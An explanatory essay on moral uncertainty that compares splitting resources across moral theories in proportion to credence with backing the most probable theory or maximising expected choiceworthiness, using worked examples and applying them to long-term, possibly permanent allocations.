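# Splitting Resources Across Moral Theories or Backing One

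## What does it mean to split resources across moral theories?

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what matters morally, or how much it matters, that would remain even if we knew all the nonmoral facts. Philosophers who study it ask how someone should act while uncertain. The question is unusually clear when it concerns resources that can be divided in any proportion. For example, a rich donor, foundation or government with a large endowment may find more than one moral theory believable and be unable to settle which is true. The decision-maker could spend everything as the most likely theory recommends, or split the endowment among the theories and spend each share as its theory recommends.

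In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. The ministers know exactly what the tax would do: people alive now would end up poorer, and people born later would on balance be better off because the climate would change less. But the ministers don't know how to weigh the two groups' interests, and a better climate model wouldn't help. This moral uncertainty differs from empirical uncertainty, such as doubt about how fast the planet will warm, which calls for more evidence about the world. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, draws the same distinction with a driver who runs red lights and a hesitant meat-eater. The driver knows that a person in the road would matter but not whether anyone will be there, whereas the meat-eater is sure that a cow dies for the steak and unsure how much a cow matters.

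Someone completely sure of one moral theory has no such problem. MacAskill and colleagues think that almost nobody is entitled to that confidence, since ethics is hard and equally thoughtful people disagree about it. They also cite evidence that people are overconfident in general, with those who report being 98% certain of something being wrong about 30% of the time. Applying that figure to ethics requires a further assumption, because nobody can check moral beliefs against known answers. Still, it seems odd to expect people to be better calibrated about morality than about everything else.

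### What "should" means when the moral theory is in doubt

What a person should do in an objective sense can differ from what they should do given what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. One will very likely relieve the complaint without curing it. Of the other two, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, and Jill cannot tell which is which. In the objective sense, she should prescribe the cure. Given what she knows, she should prescribe the safe drug, even though she is certain that one of the others is better. If a full cure counts as 100, partial relief as 90 and death as −100, the safe drug has an expected value of 90 and each of the others has an expected value of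 0.

Jill's doubt is about drugs. For doubt about morality itself, *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) uses a further sense of "should", taken from earlier work by Brian Hedden and Leora Sung. The "objective should" depends on the full truth, moral and factual. The "subjective should" allows for the agent's doubts about the facts, and the "super-subjective should" also allows for her moral doubts. Splitting is a proposal about what people super-subjectively should do, and "should" has that sense from here on unless otherwise stated.

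MacAskill and colleagues use a near-equivalent term, "appropriate", for what a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and beliefs would prefer. In their example of an inappropriate choice, a diner would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral weight, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better on one view she takes seriously and no worse on any other, so ordering the foie gras looks like a mistake even if animal welfare in fact has no moral weight.

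Some philosophers reject this line of thought. Harman's *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015) argues that a person's moral beliefs usually have no bearing on how she should act, even in the subjective sense. In one of her cases, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he already taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure that he ought to keep the promise, but speeches about the proper place of women have left him with a 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If moral doubts count, and the supposed wrong is grave enough, Bob should refuse. Harman thinks this is plainly false, because Sue would be right to resent the refusal and Bob would be to blame for it. She also argues more generally that if people should act on their moral beliefs, then someone who believes a false morality does nothing blameworthy by following it. Harman denies that a false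 morality excuses anyone, though she grants that this premise is controversial.

Weatherson reaches a similar conclusion by considering motivation. He agrees that the risk of killing a person should stop the driver, but holds that a mere probability that eating meat is wrong should not change what the meat-eater does. To act on that probability, she would have to care about rightness itself, in addition to the things that make acts right, and Weatherson follows Michael Smith in calling this a kind of fetishism.

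If Harman and Weatherson are right, a donor torn between two theories, each of which favours spending everything on its own cause, should spend everything on the cause that the true theory favours. Dividing the money would be wrong whichever theory is true. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is that nobody has access to the true moral theory except through uncertain beliefs, so a doubtful person can't use the advice to follow it. The entry also cites an argument by Podgorski (2020) that ignoring moral beliefs sometimes leads to acts that are certain to be morally worse than an available alternative, in cases where the agent's moral and factual beliefs are correlated. The usual reply seems strong enough to keep the question of splitting open, though it doesn't address Harman's point about blame.

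### Three rules for one endowment

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, here usually in a moral theory. Choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for an option are according to a given theory. Some theories only rank options from better to worse, while others also specify how large the gaps are, so that one option can be slightly better than a second and far better than a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Kantian ethics does not imply that murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

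An intertheoretic comparison is a claim about how much is at stake on one moral theory relative to another. Suppose that someone can save five people by killing one, and has equal credence in utilitarianism and in a theory that forbids killing the innocent. Refusing to kill is wrong on utilitarianism because it leads to four extra deaths, while killing is wrong on the other theory because it breaches a prohibition. To compare the stakes, we would need to know which wrong is worse, and by how much. MacAskill and colleagues call two theories "unit-comparable" when the gap between two options on one theory is some definite multiple of the gap between two options on the other. Whether theories are ever comparable in this way is one of the main disputes in the field.

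Three rules for dealing with moral uncertainty run through the rest of the discussion:

- My Favourite Theory (MFT): do what the theory with the highest credence recommends and ignore the rest.
- Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC): choose the option with the highest credence-weighted average of choiceworthiness across theories.
- Proportional splitting, or "Proportionality" in the philosophical literature: give each theory a share of resources equal to one's credence in it.

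The rules require different inputs. MFT requires only that the agent know which credence is largest. MEC requires all the credences and also numbers that are comparable across theories. MacAskill and colleagues defend it as the default when such numbers exist. Proportional splitting doesn't require these comparisons, but it does require something divisible. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who are sympathetic to it, concede that it gives no guidance to a bystander who can stop a runaway trolley only by pushing a man in front of it. A bystander with a 10% credence that pushing is right can't divide the act in proportion to that credence.

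### The 60/40 case

Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022), described a simple case in which the rules disagree. An investment banker, J, plans to give away most of her lifetime earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of the money, followed by charities that fight climate change for the sake of future generations. She has 40% credence in a theory on which the order is reversed. The two theories agree about everything else in J's life, including what she should eat, and J knows exactly what each donation would achieve, so her only uncertainty is moral. Lloyd supposes that, on each theory, a dollar does five times as much good in the favoured use as in the other.

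The running example is a simplified version. An agent has 100 units of resources, with a credence of 0.6 in theory A and 0.4 in theory B. On each theory, a unit is worth 5 in the use that theory favours and 1 in the use the other favours. For simplicity, the example assumes that the units of value are the same on both theories, which amounts to stipulating an intertheoretic comparison, and that the hundredth unit spent on a use does as much good as the first.

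| Rule | Units to A's use | Units to B's use | Total value on A | Total value on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFT | 100 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| MEC | 100 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Proportional splitting | 60 | 40 | 340 | 260 |

MFT and MEC agree in this example, but with other numbers they could disagree. MFT ignores the 5s and 1s and favours A because 0.6 is more than 0.4. MEC uses them, so raising the stakes on B can change its verdict. If a unit in B's favoured use were worth 10 on theory B instead of 5, all 100 units would go to B's use. The proportional split stays at 60 and 40 either way. Its defenders can present this as a strength, since the split doesn't depend on comparing stakes across theories, which may be meaningless. A critic will say that a rule for acting under doubt should respond when one side has more to lose.

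Kaczmarek and colleagues find it intuitive to split in a case like this, and suggest that doing so may be part of common sense. They base this on their impression of how people respond rather than on a survey. They also note two features of the case that strengthen the intuition. The uses don't interfere with each other, as deworming pills in one country neither help nor hinder soup kitchens in another. And the decision is weighty on both theories compared with the agent's other choices, so neither theory gives much reason to trade influence now for more influence later.

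### Hedging, fair division and funding policy

People use the word "splitting" for at least three different things, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

Splitting resources sometimes means hedging by a single agent. The uncertainty is all J's, she decides where the money goes, and no one who accepts theory B is due to receive any of it. She might divide the money because she wants to avoid doing very badly by the true theory. On the numbers above, the split guarantees a total of at least 260 whichever theory is true, while backing A alone risks a total of only 100. But an agent can also hedge without dividing anything, as Jill does by prescribing one safe drug.

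The word can also mean a fair division among people. Suppose that 60 people are certain of A, 40 are certain of B, and each of them owns one unit. If everyone spends as they see fit, the result is again 60 and 40, though nobody has hedged. The shares follow from who owns what. Taking the 40 units and spending them on A's favoured use would wrong their owners, but it is much less clear that J wrongs anybody by ignoring a theory to which she gives 40% credence. *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, uses a similar thought experiment in which a million people each own a faraway galaxy and choose how to use it. Another Forethought essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, examines whether trade and compromise among people with different values would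 be enough to produce a very good outcome. Both essays concern bargains between people. Lloyd's own theory applies the same idea to a single person, modelling each moral theory as an agent who owns a share of J's money. Whether this is legitimate is a large part of the dispute over proportional splitting.

Funders can also split resources as a practical policy. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite the "worldview diversification" of Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that carried out the giving of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A worldview in this sense is a bundle of moral and empirical views that together favour certain uses of resources, so the funder's doubts are partly about facts. The policy also commits the funder to less than the proportional rule does. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy gave some resources to each of several worldviews, and they describe its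 stated rationale as "somewhat imprecise". A funder could adopt such a policy for reasons that have little to do with moral doubt, for instance because good opportunities within any one field run out. Open Philanthropy's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that credences should fix the shares.

### Why ask this about the long-term future?

The literature on splitting is mostly about charitable donations, which are small compared with people's other spending, and donors who change their minds can give differently the next year. Decisions about the long-term future may have neither feature. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. At that scale, 40 units out of 100 could mean two-fifths of all the galaxies a civilisation can ever reach.

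The shares might also be very hard to change. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers a world after artificial general intelligence in which settlers have spread to other stars. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, its first owners could in principle keep it indefinitely. Owners might later sell or give away some of their systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. The argument assumes that defenders have this advantage, and nobody knows how conflict between star systems would go. Some also object that the effects of anyone's choices disappear over long enough periods. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) tries to answer that objection.

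If the shares became permanent, the choice between the rules would matter far more than it does for J. Backing theory A with all 100 units would be a permanent mistake if B is true. A 60/40 division would be a smaller permanent mistake whichever theory is true, and it would also lock in credences that more reflection might have changed.

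## Why act only on the theory you think most likely to be true?

My Favourite Theory can seem reckless when the consequences are permanent, because it commits all resources to a theory that may be only slightly more probable than its rivals. Its defenders reply that the main alternative, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), requires a way to compare how much is at stake on rival theories, and that nobody has one.

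In *On the Noncomparability of Judgments Made by Different Ethical Theories*, Gracely (1996) argues that an agent should act on the most defensible ethical system, even when it only modestly supports an action that a less credible system strongly condemns. On Gracely's account, the two systems' conceptions of ethics differ so much that "modestly" and "strongly" have no common scale, so the agent cannot weigh the support against the condemnation and refrain to be safe.

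The difficulty arises even for similar theories. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. If everyone in a population of eight billion becomes one unit better off, the total rises by eight billion and the average by one. If a unit of average well-being counts the same as a unit of total well-being, average utilitarianism will have almost no influence on someone undecided between the two theories. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, takes this example from John Broome and adds that any other exchange rate between the units seems arbitrary.

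A rule that multiplies credence by stakes can also let a theory the agent barely believes determine her choice. Suppose the agent in the 60/40 case moves 0.01 of her credence from B to a third theory, C. On C, a unit spent on C's favoured use is worth 1,000 and every other use is worthless, while on A and B, C's favoured use is worthless. A unit spent on A's use has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 5 + 0.39 × 1 = 3.39, and a unit spent on C's use has 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. MEC therefore requires her to spend all 100 units on a use that she is 99% sure is worthless. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises MEC on these grounds, and Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, lists the same problem, under the name "swamping", among the important problems for existing models. MFT avoids this result by ignoring C, but an agent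 whose favourite theory is the extreme one will still follow it.

MFT also lets the agent act on a view she holds. Gustafsson observes that many people already call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to do what their theory recommends. Someone who hedges may do what she is certain is at least slightly wrong. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman holds that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. MacAskill and colleagues accept only a weaker constraint, that she never does so instead of something she believes to be right. When she can't tell which option is right, only Zimmerman's constraint rules out choosing one she believes to be wrong.

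### Ties and indifference

Gustafsson himself defended MFT with Olle Torpman in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014). Their version, which MacAskill and Ord restate in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), fixes two faults in the simple rule.

One fault concerns ties. John has credence 0.5 in a pro-choice view and 0.5 in a radical pro-life view. If he may do whatever either view permits, he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. The other fault concerns indifference. If the favourite theory permits two options and a less credible theory forbids one of them, the simple rule permits both, even though avoiding the doubtful one has no moral cost. On the refined rule, an option is appropriate if and only if it meets two conditions:

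1. Some theory with the highest credence permits it, and the agent has not violated that theory more recently than any other theory tied with it.
2. Whenever some theory requires a rival option instead, a theory at least as credible requires this option instead of the rival.

Under the first condition, John sticks with the view he acted on last. Under the second, when the agent's favourite theory is indifferent, she consults her second-favourite, then her third-favourite, and so on. The rule also needs a way to decide when two similar views count as one theory, since dividing a favourite into variants can leave each variant less likely than a rival theory.

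Even if the agent has credence 0.5 in each of A and B, this rule doesn't let her split the 100 units between their uses, because neither theory permits the division. She may give all 100 to either use. If she gives in yearly instalments, her first gift determines the rest. For example, if she funds A's use first, she has then violated B more recently than A, so she must keep following A.

### Jackson cases

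The best-known objection to MFT uses cases modelled on Jackson's story of Jill and the three drugs, with rival moral theories in place of rival hypotheses about the drugs. Lloyd gives this example:

| Option | Value on T1 (credence 0.51) | Value on T2 (credence 0.49) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0.2 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | −10 | 10 | −0.2 |

MFT selects A because A is best on T1, which the agent thinks slightly more likely than T2. Compared with B, A scores one point higher if T1 is true and 19 points lower if T2 is true. B is nearly the best option on both theories, and many people share Lloyd's intuition that it is the only appropriate choice.

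The last column assumes that the two theories share a unit of value, which a defender of MFT denies. But the argument for B doesn't need a precise exchange rate. Suppose that one unit on T2 matters as much as *k* units on T1. Then B beats A when *k* is above about 1/18 (0.49 × 19*k* > 0.51), and B beats C when *k* is below about 20 (0.51 × 19 > 0.49*k*). Someone who thinks that comparisons between theories are extremely rough could still be confident that *k* lies in that range. To resist the argument, a defender of MFT has to say that there is no fact about *k* at all, not even a vague one, which is a much stronger claim than that the comparisons are hard to make.

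These cases are modelled on a case of empirical uncertainty that is often told about miners. Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, traces the story to an unpublished 1988 paper by Derek Parfit and notes that Donald Regan had discussed a similar case in 1980. Ten trapped miners are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking a shaft saves all ten miners if they are in it and drowns them all if they are not. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts half fill and only the lowest miner dies. When the two shafts are equally likely, blocking one leads to five expected deaths, compared with one death if neither is blocked. Blocking a shaft has the lower expected death toll only if the rescuers are more than 90% sure that the miners are in it.

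Andrić argues that blocking neither shaft remains the right choice even in hindsight, because rescuers who blocked one and happened to save everyone would still have taken an irresponsible risk. Under the empirical counterpart of MFT, rescuers with a credence of 0.51 that the miners are in shaft A should block it, which hardly anyone would defend. The miners case shows that acting on the most likely hypothesis is a bad policy when the possible losses are comparable, as they are when a life in one shaft counts the same as a life in the other. But Gracely argues that rival moral theories have no such common measure.

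In one of MacAskill and Ord's Jackson cases, hedging means dividing a resource. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and half a vial each would bring both to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Splitting the vial achieves 49 out of a possible 50 on the first view and 98 out of a possible 100 on the second. MFT rules out splitting the vial because neither view permits it.

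Susan's case doesn't support splitting in general. Splitting works so well for her because half a vial does almost as much for Anne as a whole one. In the 60/40 case, the proportional split is far from the best option on either theory. Jackson cases count heavily against MFT, but they don't show that each theory's share of resources should match our credence in it.

### Choosing the option most likely to be right

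A natural modification of MFT is My Favourite Option (MFO), under which the agent chooses the option most likely to be permissible. If many theories with little credence each agree that an option is permissible, MFO adds their credences together, whereas an agent using MFT may follow a single dissenting theory with slightly more credence than any of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar idea among seventeenth-century Jesuits, who held that one may take an action if the principle permitting it is at least as probable as the principle forbidding it.

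MFO doesn't help with Jackson cases, where the best hedge has no chance of being the right option. In Lloyd's example it selects A, just as MFT does. It also leaves the agent open to a money pump, which is a series of trades, each of which her rule recommends, that together leave her worse off for certain. MacAskill and Ord illustrate this with Ursula, who has almost equal credence in three theories:

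| Theory | Credence | Options from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.33 | A, A′, C, B |
| T2 | 0.33 | C, B, A, A′ |
| T3 | 0.34 | B, A, A′, C |

Ursula starts with A. She swaps it for B, which is better on T2 and T3. She then swaps B for C, which is better on T1 and T2, and C for A′, which is better on T1 and T3. But A′ is worse than A on all three theories. The same problem arises in majority voting, where three voters with consistent rankings can produce a group preference that goes in a circle.

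Following MFT would have protected her. T3 is her favourite theory and ranks B best, so she would have swapped A for B and then refused the other trades. As long as T3 stays her favourite and its ranking doesn't change, the choices she makes under MFT are as consistent as that ranking. Gustafsson and Torpman counted this as a major advantage of MFT.

### When the favourite changes

Gustafsson's later paper shows that the advantage disappears once credences can change. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in each of T1 and T2. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but she doesn't know which. Her credence in the theory it supports will rise to, say, 0.6, and she will then choose between "up" and "down". If the argument supports T1, going up is worth 5 on T1 and 1 on T2. If it supports T2, going up is worth 1 on T1 and 5 on T2. In either case, going down is worth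 4 on each theory.

Under MFT, she should go up either way, because going up is best on whichever theory she then finds more likely. Before she encounters the argument, the probability that it will support T1 and that T1 is true is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing by her initial credence of 0.5 in T1 gives a probability of 0.6 that the argument will support T1 if T1 is true. So always going up has an expected value on T1 of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down has a value of 4. By symmetry, the figures on T2 are the same. In general, if the argument shifts her credence by ε, always going up has an expected value of 3 + 4ε on each theory, which is below 4 whenever ε is below 1/4.

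The agent can therefore know in advance that following MFT commits her to a plan that is worse in expectation whichever theory is true. This objection is more damaging than the Jackson cases because it doesn't require comparing values across theories. Each step compares 3.4 with 4 on a single theory's scale.

She might respond by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. On T1, the best plan is to go up only if the argument supports T1, and on T2 it is to go up only if the argument supports T2, so neither theory recommends always going up. Gustafsson objects that sticking to a plan requires her to ignore the moral evidence she has since received, and that it gives one moment special authority for no good reason. One might also object that the example is contrived, because the news changes both the options and the credences. Gustafsson answers with a second case, in which an independent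 chance event determines which choice she faces. For any ε below 1/3, MFT again does worse on both theories, with an expected value of 5 + 3ε rather than 6.

He thinks other rules that avoid intertheoretic comparisons share the fault, including MFO and the Borda Rule, which scores each option by how many alternatives it beats on each theory and weights the scores by credence. He also includes two rules that rescale the theories before taking an expectation. One equalises the gap between the best and worst options, and the other equalises the variance in value across options. With two options and two opposed theories, each of these rules picks the option favoured by the theory with more credence. It is hard to see what else a rule without comparisons could do, since it can use only the credences. Rescaling over a larger set of options can avoid the result, but then what the agent should do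 now depends partly on options she can no longer choose. His examples involve pairs of indivisible options, so they don't directly test proportional splitting.

In the end, Gustafsson tentatively favours maximising expected moral value, his name for MEC. He still thinks the exchange rates between theories are arbitrary, but an agent who keeps them fixed will never follow a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory.

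### A civilisation with a favourite theory

Suppose a civilisation has credence 0.51 in theory A and 0.49 in theory B, and must allocate all the galaxies it can reach. Under MFT, it uses them all as A recommends. If its credence in A falls by 0.02 before the decision, it uses them all as B recommends. If the civilisation is divided between several theories, its favourite might have a credence of only 0.2, and it would then allocate every galaxy according to a theory it considered 80% likely to be false.

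MEC can switch just as abruptly. With the stakes of the running example, it moves everything from A to B when the credences cross 0.5. But near that point the two allocations are almost equally good by MEC's measure, so choosing the wrong one loses little expected value. At 0.51, a unit has an expected value of 3.04 in A's use and 2.96 in B's. MFT does not guarantee that the loss will be small, because it would switch at the same point even if B's stakes were a hundred times higher than A's.

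A civilisation would also expect to keep learning about ethics, and Gustafsson calls his objection "the problem of future moral progress". Suppose the civilisation has equal credence in A and B, expects one more argument to raise its credence in one of them to 0.6, and will then allocate everything. Following the new favourite has an expected value of 3.4 per unit on each theory, compared with 3 for an even division on the numbers of the running example. But if some mixed use of the galaxies were worth 4 per unit on both theories, MFT would rule it out whichever way the argument went, and the civilisation would do worse in expectation on both. It could commit itself to the mixed use beforehand, but that would bind its successors to ignore what they learn. If the argument were strong enough to raise credence to 0.9, however, following the favourite would have an expected value of 4.6 per unit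 on each theory, which is better than the mixed use.

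## Why does maximising expected choiceworthiness usually put everything in one place?

An agent who follows MEC weighs what is at stake on every theory she finds credible, so one might expect each of those theories to get something. In the 60/40 case, theory B gets nothing. Lloyd shows why with a short derivation. Suppose the agent puts *h* of her 100 units into A's favoured use and the other 100 − *h* into B's. On theory A, the total value is 5*h* + (100 − *h*) = 100 + 4*h*. On theory B, it is *h* + 5(100 − *h*) = 500 − 4*h*. Weighting the two totals by her credences gives:

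0.6(100 + 4*h*) + 0.4(500 − 4*h*) = 260 + 0.8*h*

Every unit she moves into A's use adds 0.8, so she does best with *h* = 100, which has an expected choiceworthiness of 340.

The 0.8 is the difference between the expected value of a unit in A's use, 3.4, and in B's, 2.6. That difference is the same for the hundredth unit as for the first, so she should keep moving units until none are left in B's use. On a graph, expected choiceworthiness is a sloping straight line, so its highest point is at one end, which economists call a corner solution.

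Adding theories or uses doesn't change this result, as long as every unit in a given use does the same amount of good. Each use then has a single expected value per unit, and the use with the highest value should get everything, even if it isn't the best use on any theory. If a third use were worth 4 per unit on both A and B, its expected value would be 4, and all 100 units should go to it.

The size of the lead doesn't matter either. With a credence of 0.501 in A, the agent should still give everything to A's use. If her credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4, she should switch everything to B's use once a unit there is worth more than 7 on theory B, because 0.4 × (7 − 1) equals 0.6 × (5 − 1). At exactly 7, every division is equally good, so MEC permits them all, including the 60/40 split. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that MEC permits proportional splitting only by coincidence, in ties like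 this one or when the returns to each use diminish at exactly the right rate.

### What splitting costs

A 60/40 division has an expected choiceworthiness of 260 + 0.8 × 60 = 308, which is 32, or about 9%, below the maximum of 340.

Moving 40 units from A's use to B's loses 160 if A is true and gains 160 if B is true. Splitting is in effect an even-money bet on a theory she thinks is 60% likely to be false. She may still want to split, because it raises the worst possible total from 100 to 260. But it lowers the expected total, so someone who cares only about that total shouldn't split.

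The running example understates how much splitting can lose, because the use of resources that each theory recommends still has some value according to the other. Suppose instead that it has none, and measure success as a share of the most value attainable according to the true theory. Backing A then has an expected value of 0.60, since A is true with probability 0.6 and all of that value would be attained if it is. Splitting has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

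Backing the favourite achieves an expected share equal to the largest credence, while splitting achieves the sum of the squared credences, because a theory with credence *p* receives a share *p* of the resources and has a probability *p* of being true. The sum of squares can equal the largest credence but never exceed it. With two theories, the loss from splitting is greatest when the credences are 0.75 and 0.25, where splitting achieves 0.625 instead of 0.75. With many theories, splitting can do much worse. Someone with credence 0.2 in one theory and 0.01 in each of 80 others would achieve 0.2 by backing the favourite and only 0.048 by splitting. These figures assume that complete success on one theory is worth as much as complete success on any other, which is itself an intertheoretic comparison.

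The same arithmetic applies to guessing tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who always guesses heads is right 60% of the time, while someone who guesses heads on a random 60% of tosses is right only 52% of the time. People make this kind of mistake. Lloyd cites experiments in which many people divided resources in proportion to the probabilities they faced, and a study of retirement savers who seemed to spread their money evenly over whatever funds were on offer. Savers offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money in bonds, while similar savers offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths in stocks.

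This suggests that the intuition in favour of proportional splitting may be the same bias. Lloyd replies that the moral intuition survives reflection but the financial one does not, and that moral uncertainty differs from empirical uncertainty in relevant ways. The first point is based only on Lloyd's own intuitions, so the reply depends mostly on the second.

### One charity for a small donor

The economist Steven Landsburg argued in 1997 that a small donor should support only one charity. If a charity makes the best use of her first £100, it will almost certainly make the best use of her next £100 too, because her gift barely reduces the need for more. Kaczmarek and colleagues similarly treat value as proportional to the size of a donation, reasoning that one donor's wealth is small compared with global spending on a cause. A government or a very large foundation can't assume this. MEC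 extends Landsburg's conclusion from donors who know what they value to donors who are unsure.

Commenters on *Are GiveWell Top Charities Too Speculative?* (Dickens, 2015), a post about the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, disagreed about this extension. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested that the Against Malaria Foundation would be a strong addition to a portfolio meant to do well on many worldviews, even though its long-run effects are unclear. Another commenter objected that if there is a 10% chance that only the current generation matters and a 90% chance that all generations matter equally, the long-run effects of a donation far outweigh the short-run ones in its expected value. They added that diversifying is "explicitly bad according to a linear consequentialist value system", meaning one on which twice the resources do twice the good.

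Shulman answered that the scaling factors in this sum were arbitrary. His own position was closer to giving each moral view resources in proportion to one's credence in it and then letting the views trade.

The commenter is right that a linear theory ranks a split below giving everything to the use it rates highest. But this is true of every linear theory the agent takes seriously, and it doesn't settle which one should prevail. On theory B, the 60/40 split is worth 260 and MEC's allocation is worth 100, so theory B counts much more strongly against MEC's allocation than against the split. To rule out the split, the commenter must add the premise that the agent should maximise value across theories as well as within them.

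### Treating moral doubt like any other doubt

MacAskill and colleagues defend that premise by analogy with uncertainty about facts. Expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose under such uncertainty, multiplies the utility of each of an option's possible outcomes by its probability, adds up the results, and selects the option with the highest total. Suppose Lloyd's banker, J, is sure of her moral theory but unsure which charities work. She is 60% confident that health charities do five times as much good as climate charities, and 40% confident of the reverse. If she maximises the expected good her money does, she gives everything to health charities. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason why the answer should change when the 60% and 40% are credences in moral theories.

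They point out that we can classify propositions in many ways, such as by whether they are necessary truths or whether they concern biology, and nobody thinks that each class needs its own decision theory. It would be odd if moral propositions were the one exception. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who says that treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently without being forced to is "at least prima facie inelegant and undermotivated".

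MacAskill and colleagues defend assigning probabilities to moral theories against the objection that moral truths, unlike the weather, are necessary. According to this objection, a moral theory is either true or false in all circumstances, so it makes no sense to speak of the chance that it is true. They reply that the thousandth digit of π is also a necessary truth, but someone who hasn't worked it out should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7, and should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is. Expected utility theory can handle her ignorance even though no chance process is involved.

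Their other example is harder to answer. Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences make something a person. If moral and empirical uncertainty called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind of doubt she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre. A defender of proportional splitting has the same problem. If J can't tell whether her 40% credence reflects doubt about climate charities or about the moral importance of future people, she can't tell whether to give those charities 40% of her money or none.

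Even if the analogy holds, it shows only that we should treat the two kinds of uncertainty the same way. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, and would want a risk-averse version of MEC if a risk-averse rule turned out to be right for empirical uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in expected utility theory, an outcome that is twice as choiceworthy need not have twice the utility. The straight line in the 60/40 case therefore depends on assuming risk neutrality, which the analogy doesn't justify.

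### Can anyone compare the stakes?

Averaging across moral theories requires a common scale. Kaczmarek and colleagues observe that a gambler can count dollars and a football coach can count points, but they see no obvious equivalent for moral theories. Absolutist deontology sorts acts into the permitted and the forbidden, while scalar utilitarianism only ranks outcomes as better or worse. A commenter on Dickens's post thought that comparing amounts of value across moral systems was like saying "this car is faster than that car is loud".

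MacAskill and Ord admit that no existing account of these comparisons is fully plausible, but they think some cases are easy. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries are obliged to give away a large part of their income to fight poverty. Giving to Oxfam seems obviously more important on Singer's view than on common-sense morality. The two views agree about almost everything else, including the wrongness of stealing, so that agreement provides a common standard for comparing them. MacAskill and Ord also imagine a version of utilitarianism that counts everyone's well-being except Richard Nixon's. It surely values everyone else's well-being as much as ordinary utilitarianism does.

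Lloyd disputes even the comparisons between theories that seem easy. Most people would agree that killing animals is a much more serious wrong if animals have rights than if they don't. Lloyd reads this as comparing killing animals with a benchmark, such as killing humans, within each theory, rather than comparing the theories with each other. Lloyd also doesn't accept that two versions of utilitarianism agree about how much human welfare matters if they differ only over whether animals count. Human welfare is all that matters on one version but competes with animal welfare on the other, so one could argue that it matters more on the first. These replies show that we don't have to accept the comparisons, but they don't show that the comparisons are mistaken. If two theories share a benchmark, an agent could use it as her common unit, and Lloyd would have to say that nothing makes it the right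 one.

Lloyd returns to average and total utilitarianism for positive evidence against comparisons, and argues that if we replace the one-to-one exchange rate, the same problem recurs in other choices. At a rate of 12 billion to 1, the choice whether to grow the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness matters equally on both theories. But the choice whether to grow it from 6 billion to 7 billion while lowering average happiness by 0.1% would matter about 83 times more on total utilitarianism.

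Lloyd concludes that no exchange rate is plausible in every case. That seems hasty, because a common scale doesn't require the stakes to match in every choice. On any scale, some choices will matter much more on one theory than on the other. Gustafsson's complaint that any particular rate seems arbitrary is harder to answer. Lloyd says he has no conclusive argument that comparisons are impossible.

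A related puzzle concerns theories that differ only in how large they make the stakes. Imagine a copy of theory B that ranks all options exactly as B does but makes every difference in choiceworthiness 100 times as large. If the agent moved her credence from B to this copy, MEC would require her to move all 100 units from A's use to B's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether two theories that agree about every ranking are really rivals, and what evidence could favour one over the other.

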